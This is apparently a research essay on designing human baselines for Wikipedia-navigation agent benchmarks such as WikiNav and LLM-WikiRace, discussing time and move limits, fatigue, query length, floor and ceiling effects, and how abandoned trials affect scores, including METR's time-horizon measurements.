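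An expert baseline is better for deciding whether an agent could take over work that skilled people do now. But experts are harder to define and find, and a small group of them may not include the best. Researchers can also use the word "expert" loosely, as they did in WebShop. For a navigation task, a researcher could test a large representative sample of adults, invite the top scorers back to practise, and then test them on new problems. The first test would compare the agent with adults in general, and the second would compare it with people who are good at the task. The second comparison would exclude the lucky scores that got some of them invited back.

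## Time, reading load and move limits

Even a skilled navigator can fail if the session is too short. A researcher can limit a participant's time, moves, or number of queries. For a person these limits interact, because reading takes time and each extra query leaves less time for the others. Agents do not face this trade-off. Nogueira and Cho, for example, tested theirs on 1,000 queries at hop limit 4 and 20,000 at each of the longer limits.

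People usually reach the time limit first, while agents usually reach the move limit. Hickey and colleagues allowed their models up to 100 articles, which few people could read in the ten minutes that the human players had.

The kind of limit also affects which people do well. In Zhu and colleagues' statistical model of the Prolific experiment, being ten years older reduced the odds of winning by about 41% in timed games and 19% in click-limited ones. Women had about 30% lower odds than men in timed games but did about as well as men in click-limited ones. Players chose which type of game to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, replacing a time limit with a click limit would probably change how the same people rank.

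### How much reading a WikiNav query takes

Nogueira and Cho don't estimate how much their volunteers had to read, but we can make a rough estimate from the average length of a WikiNav page, 462.5 words. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a volunteer who read four candidate pages at each of eight hops, and always chose the right one, would take about an hour to read the 32 pages, or 14,800 words.

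The table gives the same estimate for all three distances in WikiNav. The two faster speeds come from an older theory by the reading researcher Carver, who put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert doubts that people have a set of distinct reading speeds, but accepts that scanning differs from reading.

| Distance to target | Pages | Words | Minutes at 238 words a minute | Minutes at 450 | Minutes at 650 |
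|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 8 | 3,700 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 hops | 16 | 7,400 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 8 hops | 32 | 14,800 | 62 | 33 | 23 |

Twenty queries in two hours is six minutes per query, enough time to read about three pages. If the two hours had to cover 20 queries at each of the three hop limits, the volunteers had two minutes per query, enough for about one page. Someone who guessed every link correctly and read only the pages along the route would still need 16 minutes to reach a target eight hops away.

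These figures depend on assumptions about page length and reading speed. A few very long articles raise WikiNav's average page length, so most pages are shorter than 462 words. However, routes start among broad topics such as "Government", whose articles are probably longer than most. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to reread the query and choose a link. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the reading could take from 49 to 85 minutes rather than an hour. Brysbaert also cites a study in which fairly proficient Dutch speakers read 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch, which would raise the time from an hour to 75 minutes.

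The volunteers almost certainly didn't read everything. There were probably at least 55 trials at hop limit 4, or eleven per volunteer. Even if each volunteer spent two hours on that hop limit alone, the average trial could have lasted at most eleven minutes, compared with the 16 minutes in the table. The volunteers must have skimmed, looked at fewer pages, or abandoned some queries early.

Skimming saves a lot of time but lowers comprehension. Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks on the web*, tracked the eyes of 32 people as they clicked through short, edited Wikipedia articles. The participants spent an average of 39 seconds on a page when reading normally and 22 seconds when skimming. The same proportional saving would cut the eight-hop estimate from 62 minutes to 35. Their accuracy on true-or-false questions about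 the pages fell from 66% to 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so skimming removed more than a third of their advantage over guessing.

Skimming also works better for choosing links than for recognizing a WikiNav target. The eye movements suggested that participants took in linked words more fully than unlinked ones, and the sentences in a query may contain few links or none. According to Duggan and Payne's *Skim reading by satisficing*, skimmers read a passage until they stop learning much from it, then jump to the next. *Text Skimming* reports that they spend more time near the top of a page and at the beginning of paragraphs. A volunteer could therefore reach the right article but leave after missing the query sentence halfway down.

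Players have much less to read when they know the title of their target. At normal speed, a person can read about 600 words in 150 seconds, which is not much more than one average WikiNav page. Yet the players on Prolific won nearly half of their timed games, with targets two or three links away. They only had to spot useful links, and the game ended when they reached the target page.

### One edge limit, two kinds of search

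The limit of four links per page applied to both volunteers and agents but restricted them differently. At each step, an agent scores every page that its current pages link to, and its beam search keeps four routes. Pages have 4.29 links on average, so the agent scores about 17 pages a step once four routes are open, and more than 120 over eight steps. A person would need about four hours to read them all.

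The agent needs only a short calculation for each page, and a computer can work out a page's vector once and reuse it in every later trial. The edge limit restricts how many routes the agent keeps but has little effect on how many pages it examines.

In another way, the rule is more lenient for people, because the agent can't return to a route it has dropped. If the volunteers could go back, they could have tried four links from the start and then four from each of those pages. That makes 20 pages within two hops of the start and more than 87,000 within eight. But reading even the 20 pages would take 39 minutes at normal speed, so a careful volunteer would have run out of time long before reaching the edge limit.

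People also have to remember where they have been. In LLM-WikiRace, Ziomek and colleagues give the model a list of every page it has visited each time it chooses a link. A human player should see the same list on the screen, since otherwise the test partly measures memory. It would also help to record how many pages each navigator examined as well as how many links it followed, because one navigator may examine ten pages in eight moves while another examines 120 in the same number.

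### When more moves stop helping

A move limit can lower a score by ending trials that would have succeeded. To examine this, Ziomek and colleagues plotted the share of games that the language model Llama 3 70B completed against the number of steps allowed, with a separate curve for each shortest-path length. Extra steps helped at first because the model had time to recover from early mistakes, but the curves flattened well before 30 steps at every path length. They therefore set the limit for the whole benchmark at 30 steps, more than three times the longest shortest path.

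The lengths of Llama's winning games help explain the flattening. In these games, Llama took an average of 2.5 steps more than the shortest path at the easy level, 4.2 at medium and 5.1 at hard, for totals of roughly 6, 10 and 13 steps. A limit of ten steps would have prevented many of the harder wins, while doubling the limit to 60 would probably have added few.

Many of the failed games ended in loops, with the model returning to the same pages until its steps ran out. More steps are of little use to a model in a loop, although some models escape. In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram", a kind of photographic image, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors. The shortest path was three hops. At steps 9 and 15, the model was on "Parthenon" and chose "Athens" both times. At step 26, it was on "Parthenon" again, recognized the loop and chose "Ephesus" instead. It then reached the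 target before the limit, but would have failed with a limit of 25 steps.

Where the curve flattens also depends on the navigator. In the hard games it won, Gemini 2.0 Flash took an average of 14.7 steps more than the shortest path, or about 22 in total. It might well have won some of its other games after step 30, though the average comes from only six wins.

People would need their own curve of success rate against move limit. A researcher can estimate one easily by setting a generous limit, recording the move on which each player succeeds, and counting the wins that came within ten moves, or twenty. The actual success rate under a tighter limit may differ, because players who know they have only ten moves may choose more carefully. The same method works for time limits.

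### Tiredness and the order of the queries

Nogueira and Cho blamed the volunteers' low scores partly on exhaustion, but did not measure it. Studies of other long tasks give some idea of how much tiredness matters.

The largest study, *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2024), analyzed college admission exams taken by 15 million Brazilian students. The order of the questions varied between students, and they were significantly more likely to answer the same question correctly when it came near the beginning, so harder questions at the end can't explain the decline in accuracy.

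Attention also drifts during reading. In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, researchers interrupted 90 people during a reading task to ask whether their minds had wandered. Their minds wandered more often in the second half, and the effect was large. Time on the task accounted for about a quarter of the variation that other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.24). A meta-analysis, *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), found the same tendency across studies. The link between mind wandering and comprehension is weaker. In *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension*, Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues (2022) pooled 73 correlations from 25 publications and found an overall correlation of −0.21, which means mind wandering is associated with only about 4% of the variation in comprehension.

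Some people work for long periods without any visible decline in performance. In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students who spent an average of 125 minutes on each exam did equally well on both halves of two exams, and did better on the second half of a third (79% against 74%). *Toward Measuring Cognitive Endurance Capacity* tested people before and after a day's work. Their self-rated fatigue rose from 3.8 to 5.7, but most of the significant changes in their test scores were improvements, perhaps because they had taken the tests before. Brysbaert also found no sign that people read faster in short tests than in long ones.

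Exhaustion probably caused some of the WikiNav volunteers' failures, but lack of time better explains their low scores. Six minutes is too short for most of these queries, even for a rested reader.

Tiredness can also make the hardest queries look harder than they are if they come last. Nogueira and Cho don't say in what order the volunteers saw the queries. Suppose they did all the hop-limit-4 queries first, then those at 8, then those at 16. If the three sets were equally hard for people, and tiredness cut the success rate by 40% from each set to the next, the volunteers' scores would have fallen from 14.5% to 8.7% and then 5.2%, close to the actual 8.8% and 5.0%. Tiredness that severe is unlikely, and distance surely matters, but we can't tell from the published results how much of the drop each one caused. If the hardest queries came first, tiredness would instead have made the long searches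 look easier than they were.

Random order spreads the effects of tiredness and practice across the difficulty levels, but with only five people, chance could still leave most of the hard queries near the end. A safer method is to put one query from each hop limit into every group of three and shuffle within the group. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with their nine games, which they divided into three sessions with a minute's break between them. They also included each game's position in their analysis. The nine timed games took less than 23 minutes of play, and players improved as they went, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness, though that could easily change over two hours of reading.

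Shuffling the order of tasks can create a new problem when one task strongly affects the next. Fitzsimmons and colleagues always put skimming last because pilot participants had found it hard to return to normal reading afterwards. Since skimming came at the end of a session of about 90 minutes, tiredness may have caused some of the drop in comprehension, even though participants could take breaks. Holding the two parts on different days would have reduced this risk.

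Shorter sessions help for the same reason. Four half-hour sessions give a volunteer as much time as one two-hour session, although some volunteers will not come back for all four. The sessions should be at similar times of day, since Pacific Standard's *Test Scores Drop as the School Day Drags on* describes a decline over the day in two million Danish national test scores. Stamina also varies with practice. In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) had Indian primary-school pupils spend extra time on demanding mental work, and the pupils' performance then declined 22% less over the course of a task. Graduate students, who read for long stretches every week, may tire less than most people.

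Pay can change how hard people work within the same limits. Brysbaert describes experiments in which rewards led people to read faster without much loss of comprehension. A bonus for each correct answer gives participants a reason to persist with a query. But if one time limit covers many queries, the bonus may also lead them to drop hard queries for easier ones, so it works better when each query has its own limit.

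### Matching time, moves or cost

No comparison can make every condition equal, so researchers have to decide what they want to know. To test whether people or agents choose links better, they should give both the same number of moves and give people enough time that they rarely run out. Nogueira and Cho gave volunteers the same edge limit as the agents but too little time to make full use of it. Giving volunteers enough time on five queries would test this better than rushing them through twenty.

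Matching time makes sense when there is a real deadline, such as a customer waiting for an answer. The result then depends on equipment as well as navigation. Ziomek and colleagues needed six hours to run Llama through a set of games one at a time and three hours when they ran several at once, although the model was no better at choosing links. A deadline should be compared with the time a single game takes from start to finish.

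A company deciding whether to pay people or run an agent would want to compare them at equal cost. The Prolific players earned about 80p per game, which also covered a long questionnaire. Ziomek and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 costs 1.84 cents per step, so a game that uses all 30 steps costs about 55 cents. The same game costs about a third of a cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.01 cents per step. Gemini 2.0 Flash could therefore attempt the same puzzle several hundred times for the price of one human game. In the Wikipedia game, one success would be enough, because anyone can see when a player has reached the target. The extra attempts would be worth much less on a task where the answer is hard to check.

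## Query length and task difficulty

A navigator's chance of success also depends on how much information the query contains about the target. Nogueira and Cho tested people only on WikiNav's longest queries because shorter ones had proved too hard. The puzzles in LLM-WikiRace's human comparison, by contrast, were too easy, so nearly everyone finished them.

### Why longer queries are easier

A longer query contains more clues about the target's topic, which help the navigator choose links. It also gives the navigator more text by which to recognise the target on arrival.

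A failed search in the first version of the WikiNav paper shows how a one-sentence query can mislead an agent. The query describes a military exercise that uses a map or a sand table instead of troops. The agent went from sports to physical exercise, then to bodyweight exercise, and stopped at an article about the range of motion of exercise machines. The word "exercise" appears three times in the query, and the agent seems to have taken it in the wrong sense. A second sentence about officers or terrain might have corrected the mistake. Most people would understand the query without a second sentence because it mentions troops.

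Since the agent judges a page by its general resemblance to the query, it may not recognise the target from a single sentence about a side issue. Four sentences of 20 words each would make up about a sixth of an average WikiNav page, so they usually give a better idea of the whole. A person skimming the page is more likely to notice any one of four sentences than one particular sentence, and the longer query takes only about 20 seconds to read.

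The table shows the success rate of the best WikiNav agent, in percent.

| Query length | Hop limit 4 | Hop limit 8 | Hop limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 22.9 | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| 2 sentences | 41.7 | 24.5 | 17.8 |
| 4 sentences | 46.8 | 34.2 | 28.2 |

At every hop limit, the agent succeeded slightly more than twice as often with four sentences as with one. At hop limit 4, the second sentence added 19 percentage points and the next two added only 5. At hop limit 16, the second sentence added 5 points and the next two added 10. Perhaps a rough idea of the topic is enough to find a page two links away, while a longer route has more points where an extra detail can help the agent choose the right link.

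Nogueira and Cho conjecture that an agent with a short query needs a deeper understanding of language, and more planning, to make up for the missing information. This may be true of some queries, but a short query can also fit many pages equally well, in which case the navigator cannot work out which one to look for, however much it plans.

Extra text helps less when it describes something other than the target. When Ziomek and colleagues also gave their models a summary of the current page, Gemma 3 12B's success rate on easy games rose from 70.5% to 75.5%, but Llama 3 3B's fell from 51.5% to 31%. Text about the available links seems more useful. In the test by Hickey and colleagues, a program that always takes the link closest in meaning to the target won 53% of its games using summaries of the linked articles, and 29% using only their titles.

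### The pilot study

Nogueira and Cho dropped shorter queries because of a pilot study that they mention only in a footnote. They say that the volunteers could not solve enough of these queries to provide "meaningful statistics", but do not report how many people took part, how many queries they tried or solved, or which hop limits they faced.

This is a *floor effect*, in which a task is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero and the differences between them disappear. The main trial avoided it by using only four-sentence queries, so nobody knows how human performance on WikiNav changes with query length.

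The agents' scores make the pilot result somewhat surprising. At hop limit 4, the best agent lost only about a tenth of its success rate when the query was cut from four sentences to two. If people had lost the same proportion, the volunteers would have solved about 13% of two-sentence queries at that limit. That is more than the 8.8% they scored on four-sentence queries at hop limit 8, a result Nogueira and Cho considered worth reporting. The pilot may have been very small or used mostly distant targets. Shorter queries may also hurt people's performance more than agents'.

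Human scores on short queries would also have helped to test the conjecture about language and planning. If short queries demand more skill in language and planning, and people are better than agents at both, human scores should fall less than agent scores as queries get shorter. The pilot hints at the opposite, but it gives no numbers.

Dropping the short queries also made the comparison selective. WikiNav has nine sets of problems, and the human scores cover only the three that Nogueira and Cho kept because people could sometimes solve them. The best agent averaged 36% on those three sets and 27% on all nine. The volunteers' highest score, 14.5%, comes from the set on which the best agent also scored highest, so it does not represent human performance on WikiNav as a whole. But the selection did not favour lucky individuals, since different people took part in the pilot and the main trial.

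### Was it right to drop the short queries?

There is a good case for Nogueira and Cho's choice. The volunteers had little time for each query, and if all five had failed every query, the trial could not have distinguished a good navigator from a bad one or shown the effect of distance. People who fail twenty times in a row may also stop trying.

But a floor effect hides differences only between navigators who all score near zero. The best agent solved 22.9% of one-sentence queries at hop limit 4. If people had solved one in sixty, it would have been hard to compare them with one another, but they would clearly have done worse than the agent. The case for dropping short queries is stronger when people are compared with the small recurrent agent on distant targets. That agent solved only 1.7% of one-sentence queries at hop limit 16, so a human score near zero could not have shown which was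 better.

Four-sentence queries did not fully solve the problem either. The volunteers' 5.0% success rate at hop limit 16 means five successes if they attempted 100 queries, or one if they attempted 20.

Nogueira and Cho could have reported the pilot's results without extra work. A sentence like "Four people tried 60 queries and solved one" would have been much more useful than saying that they solved too few.

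The experimenters could also have used graded hints. A volunteer might start with one sentence, receive a second after three minutes and the other two after six. The experimenters would record how much of the query the volunteer had seen when they found the target, so even a hard query would usually produce some information. The scores would differ from those in separate tests of each length, because a volunteer who receives the second sentence has already explored for three minutes. For a fair comparison, the agents would also have to receive their sentences in stages.

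The experimenter could also give partial credit based on how near each volunteer came to the target. This would reveal little at hop limit 4, where everyone starts two links away, but it could distinguish among volunteers who failed on longer searches.

### When nearly everyone succeeds

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone gets close to the maximum score. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* contains a small example. A friend of the researchers, whom they describe as a human expert, won all ten games he or she played, as did four of the programs. The limit was 5,000 hops, and even a program that clicked links at random won nine games. The success rates were therefore almost useless for comparing skill. The number of hops was a better measure, averaging 45 for the friend and 155 for the best program.

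Ziomek and colleagues had the same problem with their human reference for LLM-WikiRace. They took puzzles from The WikiGame Daily, the source of their human statistics, found the same pairs of pages in their own graph, and gave them to Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models finished every game, while people finished 98.5%. On the benchmark's easy set, the same models finished between 91.5% and 95% of games.

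Because success rates were close to the maximum, Ziomek and colleagues compared extra clicks beyond the shortest path. On average, people took at least one more extra click than any of the three models. Extra clicks are a reasonable measure here because nearly all the games ended in success. On harder puzzles, the average would leave out failures, so a navigator that finished only the easiest games could look very efficient.

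People saw every link on a page, while the models saw at most 50. When a page had more, the software kept the 50 with the shortest routes to the target and listed them in random order. About 29% of the pages in the graph have at least 50 links. On pages with more than 50, the software removed many of the wrong choices that a person could have made.

Ziomek and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the main benchmark by keeping the best link and choosing the other 49 at random. Most models did about as well as before, but the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on medium games fell from 53% to 33%. Even in this test, the list always included the best link, so the trimming could account for some of the one-click difference between models and people. Ziomek and colleagues call the human figures coarse because of this difference in links, the players' varying skill and possible mismatches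 between the benchmark's graph and the site people used.

Hickey and colleagues found the reverse on random pairs of articles, where people took fewer steps than the models. Their puzzles were hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect, and GPT-4o won 71% of them. They attribute the disagreement with LLM-WikiRace to the daily puzzles being easy. That probably explains part of it, but they also tested older models and did not let the models revisit pages. Their ten-minute limit would also have cut off some of the longest human games, which makes the average successful human game look shorter.

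The daily puzzles don't show how people would do on LLM-WikiRace's hard games, because two navigators can do equally well on easy puzzles but differ on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, for example, both finished 91% of the easy games, but Gemini finished 10% of the hard ones and DeepSeek finished 17%.

### Does distance measure difficulty for people?

LLM-WikiRace defines its difficulty levels by shortest-path length: three or four hops for easy games, five or six for medium, and seven or eight for hard. Ziomek and colleagues checked this choice by testing Llama 3 70B, which finished fewer games as the shortest path got longer. They state that their benchmark does not depend on a human notion of difficulty, so its "hard" games may not be the ones people find hardest.

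In the largest study of the question, *The Difficulty of Path Traversal in Information Networks*, Takes and Kosters analysed 2,278,986 attempts by players of The Wiki Game to connect 407,268 pairs of random Wikipedia articles. Players had 120 seconds, and 28% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 98.5% for the daily puzzles. A human success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of puzzles and the limits.

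Players succeeded less often as the shortest path grew longer. The correlation between distance and success rate was −0.957, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But Takes and Kosters calculated it from six averages, one for each distance. Averaging hides the differences between individual puzzles, so the correlation doesn't show that distance can predict how hard a particular puzzle will be. The data also contain no puzzles with a shortest path longer than six links, so the two million human attempts provide no direct evidence about paths of seven or eight. Distances in this graph of 3.5 million articles also aren't directly comparable with those in LLM-WikiRace's smaller graph.

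The number of links leading to the target also predicted success, with a correlation of 0.85. Success correlated even more strongly, at 0.915, with the number of articles from which a player could reach the target in at most two clicks. These correlations also come from averages over 100 groups of puzzles. The start page mattered much less. Takes and Kosters suggest that players quickly reach a *hub*, a page with links to many parts of the site, and that the real search begins there.

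A short path can also be hard to guess. In one example, a shortest path from the article on MP3 to the one on Northern Ireland has three links and goes through "United States" and "Ice hockey". A person is more likely to look for a page about Europe and continue through "United Kingdom". The length of the shortest path measures how close two articles are for someone who already knows how all the articles are linked.

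Results from four puzzles that West and Leskovec offered repeatedly on Wikispeedia also suggest that difficulty depends on more than the length of the shortest path. The puzzles were "Pyramid" to "Bean", "Brain" to "Telephone", "Asteroid" to "Viking" and "Theatre" to "Zebra". All four have a shortest path of three clicks, but players typically needed more clicks for some than for others. West and Leskovec suggest that the useful links are less obvious in some puzzles. In their data, games with a shortest path of three clicks took an average of 6.0 clicks, almost the same as the 5.8 for all games. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most Wikispeedia puzzles have a shortest path of about three clicks.

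In WikiNav, difficulty depends on query length as well as distance, and agents differ in which matters more. The best agent did better with four sentences and a target eight links away (28.2%) than with one sentence and a target two links away (22.9%). The small recurrent agent did much worse on the first task (3.6%) than on the second (22.0%). The best agent's result may partly reflect the much larger training set for long searches. The order of difficulty might be different again for people, so to find out which puzzles are hard for them, researchers have to measure how often people solve them, as Takes and Kosters did.

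## Giving up and how abandoned trials are counted

In the WikiNav trial, a query counted as a failure if the volunteer gave up on it. Other researchers have left abandoned trials out or tried to estimate how they would have ended. The choice can change a human baseline by tens of points.

### Why trials let people stop

Research participants normally have the right to withdraw from a study at any time, so it would be odd not to let them give up on a single query. Allowing this also limits fatigue.

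Letting participants give up also saves time and money. Without that option, a WikiNav volunteer could have spent the whole session on one hopeless search. Skilled participants are expensive. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures the difficulty of software tasks by timing professionals on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used just over 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

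Removing the option to give up would not prevent people from giving up. They could click at random until their moves ran out, or leave the page open and do something else. The experimenter would then not know when they had stopped trying.

When volunteers can give up, their scores reflect persistence as well as skill. If two people navigate equally well, but one abandons each difficult query after a minute and the other keeps going for ten, the second will probably score higher.

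### Three ways to count an abandoned trial

Suppose ten people try the same query with a limit of eight hops. Two find the target on the second hop, and then four others give up. Of the four who carry on, one finds it on the fifth hop and three run out of hops.

The success rate is 30% (three out of ten) if the experimenter counts the abandoned trials as failures and 50% (three out of six) if the experimenter excludes them.

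The experimenter can also treat the abandoned trials as *censored*, meaning that their outcome is unknown after the person quit. Medical researchers do the same when patients leave a study early. The experimenter then estimates the success rate hop by hop, using only the people still searching at each hop. On the second hop, two out of ten succeed, which leaves 80% without the target. On the fifth hop, one of the remaining four succeeds, so three-quarters of that 80%, or 60%, are still without it. The estimated success rate is therefore 40%. In effect, the experimenter assumes that one of the four quitters would have succeeded, because one of the four people who continued did.

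The true figure could be far from all three. It is 30% if every quitter would have failed and 70% if every quitter would have succeeded. The ten trials alone can't narrow that range.

Counting abandoned trials as failures makes sense when the goal is to measure how often people finish a task under certain conditions, and it prevents anyone from raising their score by quitting. But the result understates what people could do if they persisted, and readers may mistake it for a measure of ability alone.

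Excluding abandoned trials is usually the worst choice. A volunteer who gave up on 18 of 20 queries and solved the other two would score 100%. The same problem arises with agents that may decline to answer. METR (2026), in a July post on ways of measuring ability, points out that an evaluation of such agents has to capture how many questions they attempted as well as their success rate on those questions. Excluding a trial is reasonable when it ended for a reason unrelated to the search, such as a browser crash.

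A different rule for counting abandoned queries probably would not have put the WikiNav volunteers level with the best agent. The number of queries they abandoned is unknown, but excluding those queries would have raised their score at hop limit 16 from 5.0% to the agent's 28.2% only if they had abandoned 82% of all queries. At hop limit 4, they would have had to abandon 69%. With so little time for each query, they may have given up often, but even then exclusion would have overstated their performance, because people tend to abandon the hardest queries.

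### Correcting for the unfinished games in Wikispeedia

The best evidence on how often people give up comes from the game Wikispeedia. West and Leskovec studied more than 30,000 paths from the game and found that players cancelled 54% of all games. Players quit at a roughly constant rate of about 10% per step. At that rate, 53% of players would still be in the game after six clicks and 48% after seven, which is consistent with about half of the games going unfinished.

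Counting only finished games makes people look more efficient than they are. Players have more chances to quit a game that needs twelve clicks than one that needs four, so long games are less likely to be finished. West and Leskovec therefore estimated how long games would be if nobody gave up.

They cite an earlier study for the method and do not spell it out, but the standard version is simple. For each step i, the researcher calculates the drop-out rate R_i, the share of players at that step who quit there. The chance that a player stays for L clicks is then

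S(L) = (1 − R_1) × (1 − R_2) × … × (1 − R_L).

If n(L) finished games took L clicks, the corrected count is n(L) / S(L). The researcher corrects the count for every length, then calculates the mean and median length from the corrected counts.

If players drop out at a constant rate of 10% per click, a player has a 66% chance of staying for four clicks, so each finished four-click game counts as about 1.5 games. The chance of staying for twelve clicks is 28%, so each finished twelve-click game counts as about 3.5. For 100 finished four-click games and 20 finished twelve-click games, this correction would raise the mean from 5.3 clicks to 6.5.

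In the Wikispeedia data, the correction raised the mean from 5.8 clicks to 8.9, counting clicks that the player later undid. The median rose only from 5 to 6, and the most common length stayed at 4. The mean rose more because the weights grow quickly with length. At a 10% drop-out rate, a single 30-click game counts as nearly 24 games, so a few very long games can strongly affect the mean. The median is safer, and it supports West and Leskovec's conclusion that drop-out alone doesn't explain why people seem so efficient.

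The correction treats an abandoned game as censored. It assumes that players who quit at a given step would eventually have reached the target, in about as many further clicks as those who kept playing.

### Are quitters like the players who go on?

Two years later, in *The Last Click*, Scaria, Philip and colleagues compared finished and abandoned Wikispeedia games. Players had completed 49% of the roughly 32,000 paths. In 38% of the abandoned games, the session expired after 30 minutes without activity. In the other 62%, the player deliberately gave up and started a new game.

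Scaria and colleagues wanted to study people who had failed to find a route, rather than people who were bored or distracted, but the site didn't ask players why they had stopped. They therefore left out timeouts and games with fewer than three clicks. They also kept only puzzles whose shortest path was exactly three clicks, so that the abandoned games would not simply be the ones with more distant targets. This left about 10,000 finished games and 6,000 abandoned ones. These choices raised the share of finished games from 49% to more than 60%, though some of the increase may come from the restriction to three-click puzzles.

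Even with the length of the shortest path held constant, the abandoned games had targets that were harder to reach. On average, 28.6 links led to the target of an abandoned game and 62.8 to the target of a finished one. The start pages differed much less, averaging 31.1 outgoing links in abandoned games and 32.4 in finished ones.

Players who eventually quit were also much more likely than those who finished to undo good moves. They went back after 11.6% of clicks that had brought them closer to the target, compared with 3.3% for players who finished. After clicks that had taken them further away, the two groups went back about equally often (23.3% and 24.2%).

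Harder puzzles could explain part of this, since a useful link is difficult to recognize when the target is obscure. Scaria and colleagues also found that quitters stop getting closer to the target after a promising start. This held when they tested it on four puzzles that many people had played, so the puzzles can't account for all of the differences between the groups.

Quitting was also fairly predictable. Given one finished and one abandoned game, a statistical model using only the start and target pages could pick out the abandoned one 70% of the time. Adding the first four clicks raised this to 80%. The test excluded finished games that had taken more than five clicks beyond the shortest path, which made it somewhat easier because those games look the most like abandoned ones.

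The correction's assumption is therefore wrong for many players. Those who quit tended to have harder targets and to be making less progress, so they would probably have needed more clicks than the players who continued. This means the corrected mean of 8.9 clicks is likely too low. In the ten-person example, the same reasoning suggests that fewer than one in four of the quitters would have succeeded, which puts the true success rate between 30% and 40%.

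The assumption is more plausible for long games. In games of ten clicks or more, finished and abandoned paths looked much alike until the last few clicks, and Scaria and colleagues suspect that many successful players got lucky. Censoring also seems reasonable for many timeouts, because someone who leaves a game to answer the phone may be no worse at it than someone who stays. Some players, though, surely let the session expire because they were stuck.

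### How quitting can look like difficulty

If people give up at a steady rate, their scores will fall with distance even if distance has no effect on their ability to find the target. If 10% quit at each hop, 81% would still be searching after two hops and 43% after eight. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so its score would not fall for this reason.

The table applies this rate to WikiNav. The third column starts from the volunteers' actual score for targets two hops away and reduces it in proportion to the number of people still searching.

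| Distance to target | People still searching (%) | Score if only quitting mattered (%) | Volunteers' actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 81 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 hops | 66 | 11.7 | 8.8 |
| 8 hops | 43 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

On these figures, quitting would explain much of the drop from 14.5% to 5.0%, but not all of it. It would explain the whole drop only if about 16% of the volunteers quit at each hop.

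Applying the Wikispeedia rate to WikiNav is an assumption, and the real rate could have been higher or lower. A hop in WikiNav can take several minutes of reading, which gives people more reason to stop. The volunteers could also explore up to four links on each page, so they may have made many more moves than the distance suggests. But Wikispeedia players are anonymous and can start a new game immediately, whereas someone who has agreed to help a researcher for two hours may feel obliged to keep trying.

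Agents can also stop too early. In a sample of failed attempts at METR's software tasks, Kwa and colleagues classified 8 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 as premature abandonment, and 16 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. The abandoned attempts counted as failures. An experimenter who excludes trials that people abandon should also exclude those that agents abandon.

### How METR treats failed human attempts

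METR uses people mainly to find out how long tasks take. It then calculates an agent's *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. If an agent completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is about two hours.

To set the length of a task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, and left out everyone who failed or gave up. For n people, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of their times, and it gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For the longer tasks, they kept 286 successful attempts. They report the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so they left out between 38% and 49% of attempts.

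Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people complete a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is two hours. But the third person would have needed more than eight hours, so the geometric mean for all three must be more than 3.17 hours. If the third person had instead given up after ten minutes, we would know only that they needed more than ten minutes, which is almost no evidence about the task's length.

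In WikiNav, giving up lowers the human score and makes the agents look better by comparison. In METR's measure, giving up leaves people who might have been slow out of the average, so the tasks seem shorter and the agents' time horizons come out too low.

Kwa and colleagues knew about this bias and had two reasons for accepting it. Estimating how people's chance of success on each task grows with time would have taken far more attempts. They also believed that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the subject. METR's payments contributed to these failures. Participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so when a task looked difficult, they could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another.

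The second reason is good, but it doesn't cover every failure, since some people presumably failed because the task was hard. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues say they have less confidence in the lengths of those tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, counting failures as they did for the models. It came to about an hour and a half, though one might have expected about eight hours, since METR paid people to spend up to that long on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because of the payment scheme and warn against comparing it directly with those of the models. Such a comparison would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals.

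METR still defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explained that treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted would increase the measured task lengths. In March, METR (2026) listed accounting for people's failures among several reasonable changes that it had not yet made, because they would require a different statistical model.

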